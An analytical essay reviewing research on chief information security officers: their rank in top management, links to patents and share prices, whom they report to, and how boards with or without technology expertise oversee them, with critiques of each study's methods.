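In the doctoral dissertation *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, Gao (2023) examined why some companies have a CISO in top management and whether those companies innovate more. The quarterly data cover 1,592 S&P 1500 companies from 2008 to late 2020. Gao searched executives' job titles for words such as "security" and counted a CISO as part of top management if the title was vice president or higher. Only 8% of the 70,650 observations met this test.

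The test is fairly broad. The IANS survey counted vice presidents separately from executives, and a vice president at a large company can be several levels below the chief executive. Gao's results may therefore reflect seniority in general more than a place in top management, strictly defined.

Companies were more likely to have a CISO at this level when others in their industry were suffering breaches. One more breach per hundred companies in the industry was associated with a probability about 0.3 percentage points higher. Companies were also more likely to have one when more of their peers did, although the evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.1). Gao suggests that companies copy their peers to keep up with them and to reassure investors.

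Reverse causation can arise across an industry as well as within a company that hires a CISO after its own breach. Suppose a criminal group starts attacking hospitals. Hospitals that have not yet been hit promote their CISOs, and the group then breaches some of them. Because the promotions came first, even a study that got the order of events right could mistakenly attribute the breaches to the promotions. It would help to compare these hospitals with hospitals that did not promote their CISOs, rather than with retailers.

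Gao measured breaches at peer companies and whether the company had a CISO in the same quarter, and few companies could decide on a senior appointment and make it that quickly. The link probably reflects periods of heightened threat that lasted longer than a quarter, rather than boards reacting to particular breaches.

In the same analysis, companies with a CIO, chief technology officer or chief digital officer were about 22 percentage points less likely to have a CISO in top management, after Gao controlled for size, finances and other differences. The posts may be partial substitutes, or companies may give responsibility for security to whichever technology executive they already have. Either way, the effect of rank on breaches is hard to study, because companies with and without a high-ranking CISO also tend to have different kinds of technology leadership.

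### Executive rank and innovation

*Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams* (Gao, Wattal and Thatcher, 2025), the published version of this work, found that companies innovated more when a CISO was in top management. In the dissertation, which measured innovation by patents, the difference was about 8%. The comparison was mostly between a company and itself at other times, adjusted for changes in its size, profits, research spending and other characteristics.

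People often expect a security officer to hold innovation back by refusing risky projects. Gao and colleagues propose three ways in which a CISO might instead encourage it:

- The CISO reduces preventable security risks that would otherwise get in the way of new projects.
- The CISO makes it possible to adopt useful but risky technologies, such as cloud computing.
- The CISO strengthens the controls that protect the company's inventions from theft.

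Gao had tested an earlier version of these explanations in a dissertation, with mixed results. If a CISO helps by explaining risks to other executives, the benefit should be smaller where those executives are already keen to take risks. Gao estimated their appetite for risk from how much their stock options gained when the share price became more volatile, and found a weaker link between CISOs and patents where that appetite was high. The link was also weaker at companies whose filings contained a growing number of security-related words, which Gao took as a sign that the CISO had less left to improve.

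The idea that CISOs help companies adopt new technology was not supported. Gao expected the link to be weaker at companies already committed to IT, again judged by the words in their filings, but found no significant difference. The idea is still one of the three explanations in the 2025 article.

The dissertation also has the most direct comparison between having a security chief and giving the post senior rank. Companies whose security managers were all below vice president had no more patents than others (the estimated difference was −1.6%, which was not statistically significant). Companies had fewer patents in the year after a CISO left top management. If the results are right, companies get this benefit only when the security chief has senior rank.

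CISOs who had spent a larger than average share of their careers in the company's own industry were associated with 14.7% more patents. For the others, the estimate was 4.5% and not statistically significant. Gao argues that CISOs who know the industry's regulations and typical threats need less trial and error. Only 16 of the 418 CISOs in the sample had a degree in security.

There are good reasons to doubt that the CISOs caused the extra patents. Gao compared whether a company had a CISO in a quarter with its patent applications in the same quarter, but an invention usually takes much longer than that to develop. A company expanding its technology business might promote its CISO and file more patents at about the same time, without one causing the other.

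Gao tried to deal with this by using breaches and CISO appointments at industry peers as instrumental variables, assuming that they affect a company's patents only through the CISO. The resulting estimate was positive and statistically significant, but 60 times as large as the original. Taken literally, it would mean that a CISO multiplies a company's patents by more than 100.

No security officer has an effect of that size, so the assumption is probably wrong. An industry that is rapidly going digital may have more breaches, more CISOs and more patents. The two instruments passed a standard statistical check, but it only tests whether their estimates are compatible, which can happen when both instruments are flawed in the same way.

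Patents are also a poor guide to security. Two of the three explanations in *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams* depend on the CISO making the company more secure, but an increase in patents does not show that this happened. A CISO who persuaded executives to accept more risk could increase both patents and breaches.

### What investors make of an appointment

Share prices offer another way to judge the post, since investors have money at stake and react quickly. In *The Impact of CISO Appointment Announcements on the Market Value of Firms*, Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2022) collected listed companies' announcements from 2012 to 2019 of appointments to CISO, chief security officer and similar posts. After removing companies with other important news at about the same time, they had 37 announcements left.

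They used an event study, which estimates how a share price would have moved without the news. For each company, they looked at 120 days of earlier trading to see how its shares usually moved with the market. They then calculated the part of the movement around the announcement that the market did not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

Here *β* is how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and *α* is their usual return when the market does not move. If Marlow's shares rise by 1.5% on a day when the formula predicts 0.7%, the abnormal return is 0.8%.

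The average abnormal return over the three days around an announcement was 0.77%, which was significant at the 5% level. The estimate is imprecise, with an implied 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 1.5%. The return was positive for 22 of the 37 announcements, and 37 coin tosses would give at least 22 heads about one time in six.

Ford and colleagues also tried nine other periods, from two days to about a month. None gave a result significant at the 5% level, and in one the apparent gain had largely disappeared by the second day after the announcement. They used the three-day period for the rest of their analysis because it gave the strongest result, which makes a chance finding more likely.

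The average gain came entirely from financial companies. Their 17 announcements had an average abnormal return of 1.78%, significant at the 1% level. The average for the other 20 works out to about −0.1%. Investors may care more about security at banks, whose customers trust them with money, but the study is not evidence that appointing a CISO raises share prices in general.

Companies' shares rose by more than 3% on average when the new CISO was also a vice president or senior vice president, compared with 0.43% when the new appointee had only the CISO title. This suggests that rank may matter, but the first group included only four announcements, too few to support a conclusion. The effect of the 23 CISO-only appointments was not statistically significant, and the abnormal return was not positive for most of them.

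Investors were also probably not just pricing in fewer breaches. For a company worth $10 billion, a gain of 0.77% is $77 million, or about 15 times the average cost of a breach in the 2026 edition of IBM's report. Investors might have had rare disasters in mind, which that average excludes. They might also have taken the appointment as a sign of good management, or welcomed the publicity.

Twenty-one of the announcements named the new officer's superior. Ford and colleagues expected investors to respond best when the officer reported to the chief executive, but returns were higher when the officer reported to the chief operating officer or chief financial officer. None of the differences was statistically significant.

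## Whom the security chief reports to

Most CISOs still report to IT leadership, including 64% of those in the IANS and Artico Search survey. The other 36% reported to a business leader, such as the chief executive, chief operating officer, general counsel or chief risk officer. CISOs with executive titles were significantly more likely than vice presidents and directors to report outside IT (Hildreth, 2026, *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*). A study of reporting lines may therefore also measure the effect of rank.

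The figure for the CIO is lower in company filings. US public companies must now describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risk. Derek Dye analyzed the reports of 200 of the largest companies for CSO Online's *Cybersecurity trends in SEC filings* (2026). Security chiefs most often reported to the CIO in both years, with figures of "~49" for 2024 and "~48" for 2025.

Dye gives no unit for these numbers, but they are almost certainly counts of companies, because the article's other pairs of numbers are. For example, 137 and then 142 companies put a CISO in charge of security, which Dye describes as over 70%. If the reporting numbers are also counts, the CISO reported to the CIO at about 24% of the 200 companies. For more than 50 companies, Dye could not identify the CISO's superior, so the CIO's share among the rest was about a third. Chief executives, chief financial officers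 and chief technology officers were also common superiors, but none was clearly the second most common.

The gaps are unsurprising because a company can provide the information covered by the disclosure rule without naming the CISO's superior. According to *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*, by Handler, Lapitskaya and colleagues, the rule covers which managers are responsible for cybersecurity risk, how they learn of incidents and how they report to the board. Dye's counts are also approximate. Two AI models extracted the data, and where they disagreed, one of them chose between their answers. This step changed 10–30% of the entries, depending on the question.

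The newsletter Material Incidents also used annual reports and found that nearly 40% of CISOs reported to a CIO. Another 31% reported to a chief executive, chief risk officer or chief technology officer. The IANS figure of 64% is higher partly because it counts CISOs who report to anyone in IT leadership, including chief technology officers, and partly because IANS surveys smaller companies too.

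### Solid and dotted lines

A CISO can also report to more than one person. On an organization chart, a solid line leads to the CISO's formal superior. A dotted line leads to someone the CISO keeps informed, who may give guidance but has no formal authority over the CISO. Suppose Marlow Freight's CISO has a solid line to the CIO and a dotted line to the general counsel. If the CIO cuts the security budget, the general counsel will hear about it but cannot restore the money.

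Surveys that mix solid and dotted reporting lines are hard to compare. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, 40% of security chiefs reported to the chief executive, 27% to the board, 24% to the CIO, 17% to a chief security officer and 15% to a chief privacy officer. These shares add up to 123%, and Security Intelligence suggests that PwC counted dotted lines as well as solid ones. The publication contrasts PwC's figures with a Ponemon report in which 50% of CISOs reported to the CIO, although 60% had a direct channel to the chief executive for serious incidents.

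Security Magazine reports that in a 2024 survey by ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit and security, 49% of security teams answered to a CISO, who most often reported to the CIO (26%) or the chief executive (23%). The last two figures may be shares of all teams rather than of CISOs, since they add up to exactly 49%. If so, about 53% of the CISOs reported to the CIO.

A dotted line may also serve a legal purpose. After a breach, the company can show regulators how often its directors and chief executive met the CISO, according to a commentary on the BreachExchange mailing list.

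### Where new CISOs start

IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) describes a typical progression. Security begins with specialists in IT operations, who become a recognized group under an IT manager. The company later appoints a CISO under the CIO and finally makes the CISO an executive alongside the CIO. The last step depends on how critical the company considers security to its business.

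Hiring announcements suggest that many companies skip a stage. In their 2017 article, Karanja and Rosso found 55 companies that announced in a press release between 2010 and 2014 that they had hired a CISO. They used company reports and organization charts to check whom each new CISO reported to.

| Type of post | Chief executive | CIO | Someone else | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 35 |
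| Existing | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 55 |

Of the new hires, 49% reported to the chief executive and 29% to the CIO. Newly created posts were more likely to report to the chief executive and existing posts to the CIO, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.011). Karanja and Rosso suggest that creating a post at a high level is politically easier than moving an existing one. The sample probably overstates the share of CISOs who report to the chief executive, because companies are more likely to announce senior hires.

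Some companies create the post after a breach, so CISOs who report to the chief executive may be unusually common at recently breached companies, even if the reporting line has no effect on security. Target was one exception. Its new security chief in 2014 reported to the CIO, which revived the debate over reporting lines.

### The argument for independence from IT

The usual argument for moving the CISO out of IT has three premises:

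1. Companies reward the CIO for delivering technology on time and at low cost.
2. Security work delays technology projects and adds to their cost.
3. A superior influences what senior management hears and may hold back bad news about the superior's own work.

If all three are true, a CIO has a motive and an opportunity to neglect security, so the CISO should report to someone outside IT.

CIOs have reasons to put delivery first. In CrowdStrike's *where ciso belongs in it org chart*, a practitioner named Sleiman says that CIOs want performance and functionality, and that security affects at least one of these in every project. Karanja and Rosso cite research that divided CIOs into four types, only one of which kept a focus on security.

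CIOs can also lose their jobs when security fails. Target's CIO and chief executive both resigned after its breach. But CIOs still have more incentive to deliver projects on time than to fix security weaknesses, because a late project is visible at once, while a weakness may go unexploited for years.

Other superiors have conflicts of interest too. A chief financial officer has an interest in holding down spending. ISACA's *The Role of the CISO and the Digital Security Landscape* raises a separate objection based on segregation of duties, the principle that people should not check their own work. Some IT controls protect the company's accounts, for which the chief financial officer is responsible, so the paper answers "it depends" on whether the security chief should report to that officer. It mostly favors reporting to the chief executive, at least in mature and complicated multinationals,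 and mostly opposes reporting to the audit committee, which would have to judge controls it was running.

Security work usually delays a project less when it starts early. Fixing a weakness in a design may take an afternoon, while fixing it after launch may mean rebuilding the system. The main reason for keeping security close to IT is that the CISO's staff need to be involved when engineers choose and build technology. IBM found that DevSecOps was associated with the largest savings on breach costs, which fits this view but does not show who should supervise the CISO.

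The credit bureau Equifax, which announced a huge breach in 2017, had separated security from IT. Its security chief had once reported to the CIO, but the two had strong personality conflicts, so the company moved security under its legal department. Both officers were later replaced, but the split remained. According to an analysis quoted by Krebs on Security (2018), IT and security rarely communicated or coordinated, which left serious gaps in the company's defenses.

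After the breach, Equifax had its CISO report to the chief executive rather than moving security back under the CIO. The case is therefore evidence against separating security from IT without making them work together, but not evidence that the CISO should report to the CIO. A single company also can't show how often separation causes such trouble.

Information can fail to reach the top even if the CIO suppresses nothing. Karanja and Rosso warn that a CISO under the CIO may be less willing to reveal flaws that reflect badly on the CIO. A dotted line to the chief executive would only partly solve this, because the CIO would still set the CISO's pay. But superiors outside IT may filter information too. A general counsel might discourage written warnings that could later be used in court, and a chief executive might keep bad news from the board.

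Some practitioners think a superior's support matters more than their title. Drew Martin, CIO of the restaurant chain Jack in the Box, told CrowdStrike that CISOs should stay under the CIO but have influence well beyond IT. Rob Clyde of ISACA told Cybersecurity Dive that the ideal structure depends on the organization.

A CISO may well be better off reporting to a supportive CIO than to an indifferent chief executive. But support depends on the person, and a CISO may lose it when the CIO leaves or when a warning concerns the CIO's favorite project. A formal way to bypass the CIO is most useful then. The need for independence is therefore a good reason to create one, but a weaker reason to move the whole security department out of IT. A company could leave security engineers inside project teams while someone outside IT set the CISO's pay and received the CISO's warnings.

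### Reporting lines and operating income

The third essay in Gao's dissertation tests whether the reporting line affects a company's financial performance, but does not examine breaches. Gao calls the reporting line "within-group" if the CISO reports to the head of IT, meaning an IT executive who reports directly to the chief executive, and "across-group" if the CISO reports to someone outside IT.

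The data cover S&P 1500 companies outside the IT industry from 2016 to 2020, with about 12,000 quarterly observations in the main analysis. Gao took reporting lines from TheOfficialBoard, a database of organization charts. Gao measured "security awareness" by counting security-related words in executives' presentations on earnings calls, where companies discuss their results with investors, and comparing each company's count with its industry's median.

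The outcome was operating income in the next quarter, also relative to the industry. In simplified form, the model was:

next quarter's income = company effect + quarter effect + *b* × awareness + *c* × (awareness × CISO outside IT) + *d* × (awareness × no CISO) + other factors

The company effect controls for differences between companies that stay constant over time, and the quarter effect controls for changes common to all companies. The coefficient *b* measures the link between awareness and income when the CISO reports to the head of IT. The link is *b* + *c* when the CISO reports outside IT, and *b* + *d* when the data show no CISO in either position.

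| CISO's position | Calculation | Link between awareness and income |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the head of IT | −1.526 | −1.526 |
| Reports outside IT | −1.526 + 1.789 | +0.263 |
| No CISO in the data | −1.526 + 1.330 | −0.196 |

More talk of security was thus associated with lower income at companies whose CISO reported to the head of IT, but not at those whose CISO reported outside IT. The difference of 1.789 was statistically significant at the 5% level and remained so when Gao allowed for different trends in each industry. Companies with a CISO outside IT did not have significantly higher income overall, and their advantage appeared only in how income varied with security awareness.

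There was no significant difference among IT companies. Gao concludes that the result holds only in other industries, but the estimate for IT companies was too imprecise to support that conclusion.

The main result also rests on little data. The CISO reported to the head of IT in only about 3% of observations (roughly 375 company-quarters) and to someone outside IT in about 2% (roughly 235). Many other companies surely had a CISO whom the database did not list or who ranked too low to count.

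The estimates are also implausibly large. Operating income is in logarithms, and the range of the word counts indicates that they are in logarithms too. If executives went from using no security-related words to using one, the model would imply that operating income was about 65% lower in the next quarter under a CISO who reported to the head of IT, and about 20% higher under a CISO who reported outside IT. Gao acknowledges that security incidents can prompt executives to talk about security. Incidents can also reduce income, so they may explain part of the link between such talk and income.

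Even if the result is right, it may not mean better security. Gao expected executives outside IT to weigh security against the company's other needs, approve a more "balanced" budget and choose measures that disrupt work less. Some of the higher income could then come from spending less on security, which might make breaches more likely. Advocates of independence usually hope instead that a CISO outside IT will win more money for security and be able to insist on inconvenient measures.

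### Confidence in the security team

People sometimes cite ISACA's 2019 survey of more than 1,500 cybersecurity managers and practitioners as evidence against reporting to the CIO. According to ISACA's announcement, which Information Security Buzz published, 34% of respondents were highly confident in their security team's ability to detect and respond to threats. Confidence was highest where the team reported to a CISO and lowest where it reported to a CIO.

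However, the survey asked whom the security team reported to, not whom the CISO reported to. A team can report to a CISO who reports to the CIO. The comparison is therefore closer to one between companies with and without a CISO in charge of the team, and provides little evidence about whom the CISO should report to.

Confidence is also weak evidence of security. Respondents were judging teams that many of them belonged to or managed, and nobody checked their answers against actual incidents. Better monitoring may lower a team's confidence by revealing more intrusions.

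In ISACA's 2021 survey, confidence in detecting attacks no longer differed significantly between teams that reported to a CISO and teams that reported to a CIO, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2023* found that companies whose boards gave security priority, and whose security strategy matched their wider objectives, were more likely to have a security team that reported to a CISO. Companies without this alignment were more likely to put the team under the CIO. The reporting line may therefore reflect how seriously a company already takes security, which could explain the earlier result.

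### Losses, detected attacks and breaches

The strongest figures in favor of independence from the CIO come from a 2014 survey of more than 9,000 respondents by PwC and the magazines CSO and CIO. According to CSO Online's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014), organizations whose CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. Losses were also lower when the CISO reported to almost any other senior leader instead of the CIO, and the 2013 survey had similar results.

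These figures at least concern harm, but they are self-reported, and the comparison does not appear to adjust for differences such as organization size. Suppose that large organizations lose $1 million a year to security incidents and small ones lose $100,000, whoever supervises the CISO. If half of the CISOs who report to the chief executive work at small organizations, the average loss in that group is $550,000. If only 22% of those who report to the CIO do, their group's average is $802,000, which is 46% higher even though the reporting line has no effect.

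The column was a reply to the security analyst John Pescatore, who had claimed "zero real-world correlation" between security and reporting to the CIO. That claim was too strong, because the survey shows a correlation between reporting to the CIO and both losses and downtime. The correlation doesn't establish that moving a CISO would reduce either.

In *Who Should the Chief Information Security Officer Be Reporting To?* (2015), Karanja and Bhatt proposed comparing financial results and downtime by reporting line at companies that hired a CISO between 2007 and 2014, but they presented no findings. Karanja and Rosso's later article covers part of the same period but leaves open whether hiring a CISO improved security.

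Gao cites one study of reporting lines and security performance, by Steinbart and colleagues in 2018. In Gao's summary, companies whose CISO reported outside IT had fewer security-related weaknesses in their internal controls and detected and stopped more attacks. These results are better evidence for independence than confidence or operating income. But a company may stop more attacks because it has better defenses or because it faces more attacks, and the number stopped doesn't measure how many succeeded.

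No published study appears to link the CISO's reporting line to how often companies are breached, so it is unknown whether moving the CISO out of IT makes breaches more or less frequent.

Such a study would be difficult with a sample the size of Gao's, which has about 235 company-quarters with a CISO outside IT, or about 59 company-years. In the sample that Haislip and colleagues used in 2017, about 1.3% of company-years had a reported breach. At that rate, Gao's group would have had fewer than one breach. Even at five times that rate, it would have had only about four, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Annual reports could now provide a larger sample, since Dye was able to identify the CISO's superior at up to 150 companies in a single year.

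## Access to the board, and directors who understand technology

A CISO with access to the board can warn the directors even if a superior would rather not pass the warning on. But companies grant different kinds of access, and a warning does little good if the directors cannot judge how serious it is.

Suppose the CISO of Marlow Freight discovers that nobody has ever tested the backups of its truck dispatch system. If the CISO only sends the board written reports, the CIO may edit them first, and the directors may read that Marlow keeps full backups. If the CISO presents in person, a director can ask when Marlow last restored data from a backup, but the CISO has to answer in front of the CIO. In a meeting without other managers, the CISO can add that the CIO has twice refused to pay for a test. But if no director knows that untested backups often fail, the directors may not ask about tests,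 or be alarmed to hear there were none.

### What boards hear from CISOs

Most CISOs now brief their boards. IANS's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports on a study with Artico Search and The CAP Group, a firm that advises directors, based on surveys of 663 CISOs in North America and 17 board directors. Of the CISOs, 95% regularly updated the board. About 60% dealt with the full board, and about 35% only with a committee.

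According to IT Brew's *CISOs are meeting with board leaders but are they being heard* (2026), 51% of the CISOs who met directors quarterly had 15 to 30 minutes per meeting and a quarter had less, so about three-quarters had no more than two hours a year. SecurityBrief US's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026) reports that only 10% of CISOs influenced financial decisions and 15% took part directly in setting strategy.

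While 82% of directors found the CISO's reports on regulatory trends at least satisfactory, 47% said the same of explanations of how evolving threats would affect the company. One director, quoted in IANS's *Boards Give CISO Cybersecurity Reporting a Mixed Grade* (2026), wanted updates to focus more on "what's coming next".

The study's most quoted figure is that only 30% of boards, or about five of the 17 directors, described their relationship with the CISO as strong and collaborative. Even if IANS had chosen the directors at random, the true share could be from about 10% to 56%. IANS also concludes that good oversight depends more on how deep the discussion is than on how often CISOs report. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how secure the companies were. Its published figures also do not separate CISOs who can meet directors alone from those who can meet them only with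 management present.

Company filings show similar variation in board access. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* reviews the annual reports and proxy statements (the documents sent to shareholders before they vote) of 80 of the 100 largest US companies.

| What the company disclosed | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CISO informs the board or a committee about cybersecurity | 16% | 22% | 41% | 78% |
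| The CIO does so | 13% | 11% | 20% | 24% |
| At least one director's biography mentions cybersecurity | 46% | 59% | 66% | 74% |

The share of companies naming the CISO almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, probably largely because the SEC began in 2023 to require companies to describe how their boards oversee cybersecurity risk. Many of these CISOs may already have been briefing the board, so the increase does not show that CISOs' access grew as much. *Inexpert Supervision* (Lowry, Vance and Vance, 2025) notes that the SEC had also proposed making companies disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise but dropped that requirement. Mentions of cybersecurity in directors' biographies therefore stayed voluntary, and they grew by eight percentage points over the same two years, about as fast as before.

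### Whether directors can judge what they hear

EY's figures suggest that most of the largest companies have a director who knows something about cybersecurity. *Inexpert Supervision* examined a random sample of 1,000 companies from the Russell 3000, an index of US companies of all sizes, and found that only 14.7% disclosed a director with cybersecurity or related experience. Company size explains part of the gap, but EY's measure is also generous, because a director's biography may mention cybersecurity even if the director has only supervised it from a committee. EY lists briefings, conferences and certifications among the ways a director can build such knowledge.

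Directors disagree about whether they need cybersecurity expertise. Nearly half of those surveyed by the accounting firm BDO thought board members need it, according to Geller (2026), in *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *growing CISO role poses risks for companies* (2026) says boards almost universally accept that cybersecurity is a matter for them but may not know what to do about it.

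*Inexpert Supervision*, by Lowry, Vance and Vance, provides the closest look at these meetings. It draws on interviews with 20 directors (five of whom had worked in cybersecurity management), 11 executives responsible for security, and seven consultants. All the executives reported to the board, so the interviews mostly concern companies where the security chief already had access to it.

Directors without expertise often asked general questions, such as "How are we doing?", or asked whether a breach in the news could happen to their company. Many relied on the CISO to explain the subject, say what a good security program looks like and decide what the board should see. One CISO gave the board a list of questions to ask the CISO. *Inexpert Supervision* calls this "circular governance", because the CISO sets the terms of their own supervision.

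Such a board may not notice when a CISO leaves out bad news. Of the 16 executives and consultants with a recorded view, 12 were concerned that CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. Four of the five expert directors agreed, but fewer than half of the other directors did. In a follow-up survey, 33 CISOs estimated how many CISOs do this, and their median answer was 40%. These are guesses about other people's conduct, although CISOs are better placed than most to make them.

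One CISO described a former CIO's standing instruction to show performance to the board in the best possible light. The CISO presented to the board in person but was still subject to that instruction. A private meeting with directors, or a director who knew enough to doubt the presentation, might have changed that.

At another company, a director who was also a working CIO asked for an independent review of security. The CISO said the review would not have happened otherwise and that it forced the security team to measure its own progress. A director without such a background volunteered for regular meetings with the CIO and CISO, which the CIO described as three or four hours of training for the director.

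Directors without expertise did not want a specialist because a former CISO might contribute little on other subjects, technical knowledge goes out of date, and the board can hire consultants. The experts replied that a board has to know something about security to choose consultants and judge their work. The disagreement is partly about what directors are supposed to do. General business judgment may be enough if their job is to make sure that a competent person runs security, but it probably isn't if they also have to check what that person tells them.

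The interviews support the second view, but they do not show that expert boards prevent breaches. The researchers acknowledge that people with expertise have an interest in saying it matters. They also found interviewees through other interviewees and did not compare the companies' breach records.

### Technology committees

Boards can also assign oversight of technology to a specialized committee, but most leave cybersecurity to the audit committee. Audit committees oversaw cybersecurity at 78% of the companies in EY's 2025 review, and technology committees did at 11%.

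*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2018) examined breaches reported from 2005 to 2014. Companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than those without one. The difference came mainly from young committees and from breaches caused by outsiders. As a committee became more established, its company became less likely to have a breach.

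A committee that improved detection could produce this pattern. In its first years it might uncover intrusions that the company would otherwise have missed, and the company might later fix the weaknesses behind them. Higgs and colleagues propose that companies create these committees partly to signal that they can detect and respond to breaches.

The same pattern could arise even if committees had no effect on breaches. Suppose that each of 1,000 companies has a 2% chance of a breach every year. In the first year 20 have one, and 10 of those respond by creating a technology committee. Another 10 companies that had no breach create one for unrelated reasons. At the end of the year, half of the companies with a committee have had a breach, compared with about 1% of the rest. The next year, every company again has a 2% chance. New committees would therefore appear to increase the risk of a breach,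 and this apparent effect would disappear as they got older.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing companies with long-standing committees to similar companies that never had one. If companies merely form committees in response to breaches, their breach risk should eventually return to the level of the companies without one, but if committees improve security, it should fall below that level.

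Higgs and colleagues also found that companies with a technology committee saw a smaller fall in their share price after an external breach. Investors may take the committee as a sign that the company will handle the breach well, whether or not it made the breach less likely.

### Technology experience at the top of large companies

The evidence is more favorable for directors with ties to technology companies. In *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, Li, Krause and Withers studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. They looked at whether the chief executive had worked in IT, and whether the board had "interlocks" with technology companies, meaning that a director also sat on a technology company's board. Both were associated with a lower likelihood of a breach at larger companies, compared with smaller ones. Each also helped more when the other was present.

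Company size has a moderating effect here, like that of the CISO in the study of CIOs' outside board seats. A simplified version of the model for chief executives is:

change in breach risk with an IT-experienced CEO = *c* + *d* × company size + *e* × board ties

The study found that *d* and *e* are negative. This alone does not show that an IT-experienced CEO makes a smaller company safer, because that also depends on *c*. "Smaller" also means smaller within the Fortune 500, so the study provides little evidence about a company the size of Marlow.

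An earlier version, presented at a conference in 2023 and covering 2010 to 2019, put the result the other way round. It found that large companies were more likely to suffer cyberattacks, but less so when the chief executive had IT experience and the board had ties to technology companies. The two statements can describe the same numbers, as these invented yearly breach risks show:

| Company | CEO without IT experience | CEO with IT experience |
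|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 4% | 4% |
| Larger | 10% | 7% |

An experienced CEO lowers the larger company's risk by three points. Put another way, being large adds six points of risk under an inexperienced CEO and three under an experienced one. The later version therefore does not independently confirm the earlier one, especially since the two samples overlap in most years.

Still, the biases that can make CIOs look harmful should have weakened this finding too, because companies that depend on technology attract more attacks and some companies recruit such leaders after a breach. The result also agrees with *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, in which companies whose CEOs had IT expertise had fewer reported breaches.

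However, companies that take security seriously for other reasons may also prefer leaders with a technology background. An interlock is a loose measure of expertise. A retired banker who sits on a software company's board would give Marlow a tie to technology but might not be able to question its CISO.

Reverse causation may help explain why these results look better than those for technology committees. A board can create a committee within weeks of a breach, but a CEO's career and most directors' other appointments go back years.

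### Pay, directors' connections and the speed of disclosure

In the dissertation's second essay, Gao examined how quickly companies told investors about breaches. US public companies report important events to the SEC on Form 8-K. At the time, they had to decide for themselves whether a breach was "material", meaning important enough to investors, and how soon to report it.

Gao started with 769 breached companies and found only 94 such notices. The final sample covered 725 companies from 2008 to 2020. For each company's first breach, Gao counted the days from the first public report elsewhere to the 8-K, so the measure leaves out any time the company kept the breach entirely secret. Gao treated companies that never filed as not having filed yet. A higher filing rate can therefore mean that more companies filed, that they filed sooner, or both.

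Gao then related the filing rate to the average pay of two groups, technology executives (such as CIOs and CISOs) and all other executives:

filing rate = baseline × exp(0.121 × log of technology executives' pay − 0.138 × log of other executives' pay + other factors)

Doubling technology executives' pay was associated with a filing rate about 9% higher, and doubling other executives' pay with a rate about 9% lower, both significant at the 5% level. A change of about 13% corresponds to pay 2.7 times as high. Gao attributes it to a 1% rise in pay, which misreads the logarithms.

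Gao's explanation is that companies reward technology executives for solving problems quickly, while other executives' rewards depend more on the share price and the company's reputation. The chief executive and chief financial officer are also personally accountable for the accuracy of the filing, so they have more reason to wait until they are sure.

The result may have another explanation, because the pay data cover only each company's five to nine best-paid executives. A company with no technology executive in that group counts as paying technology executives nothing. Judging by the mean and spread of the figures, only about one observation in six includes any pay for a technology executive. The result may therefore mostly reflect differences between companies with and without a technology executive in the group. Companies with one may depend more on technology, which would make a breach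 more likely to matter to their investors.

About a third of the observations also seem to show no pay for other executives, although every company has a chief executive. Missing data may therefore have counted as zero. When Gao separated the chief executive's pay from everyone else's, neither was significantly related to the filing rate.

Gao also counted the connections that independent directors had, through a shared employer, university or club, with board members at companies that had already been breached. The dissertation calls this measure "board cybersecurity intensity", though it does not capture the directors' own expertise. These connections weakened the link between technology executives' pay and faster notices, and strengthened the link between other executives' pay and slower ones. Gao concludes that directors with access to experience of breaches slow disclosure, contrary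 to what the SEC expected from more board expertise.

Experienced directors may take longer to disclose a breach because they know that early estimates are often wrong and want to find out what the intruders took before telling investors. They may also seek outside advice that a less experienced board would not think to ask for. A less creditable reason is that they may have seen another company's share price fall after it disclosed a breach and hope to delay the same result.

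Gao favors the view that such boards demand more information. If so, their notices should be more accurate and need fewer corrections. Delaying to protect the share price would not make the notices more accurate. In either case, investors would be trading without the facts in the meantime.

But the evidence that these boards are slower is very weak. Adding the terms for connections and pay left almost every other estimate unchanged to three decimal places, probably because no company filed a notice while its board had such connections. The added terms would then have nothing to explain. Taken literally, one estimate implies that a one-unit rise in connections cuts the filing rate by a factor of more than 100,000.

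It would not be surprising if no company filed a notice in a quarter when its connections measure was above zero. The measure's mean and spread suggest that it was above zero in only about 100 of the 17,020 observations, each covering one company in one quarter. Companies filed a notice in about one observation in 200, so 100 observations would include an average of half a notice by chance alone.

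In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that gives companies four business days to disclose a breach after deciding that it is material. Executives and directors can still delay disclosure by taking longer to decide.

### Separating access from expertise

None of this research isolates the effect of the CISO's own access to the board from that of the board's expertise.

| Research | CISO's access | Expertise at the top | Outcome |
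|---|---|---|---|
| IANS survey | Frequency and length of meetings | Not compared | Opinions of the meetings |
| EY's review | Disclosed by companies | Disclosed by companies | None |
| *Inexpert Supervision* | All the executives had it | Expert and other directors | Opinions of the oversight |
| Higgs and colleagues | Not compared | Technology committees | Reported breaches |
| Li, Krause and Withers | Not compared | CEO's experience and directors' ties | Breaches |
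| Gao's second essay | Not compared | Directors' connections to breached companies | Speed of disclosure |

The interviews come closest, because they compare expert and non-expert directors who all hear from CISOs. They suggest that access is more useful when a director can question what the CISO says. If that is right, a study of access alone might find no average benefit, even if access made a difference at companies with expert directors.

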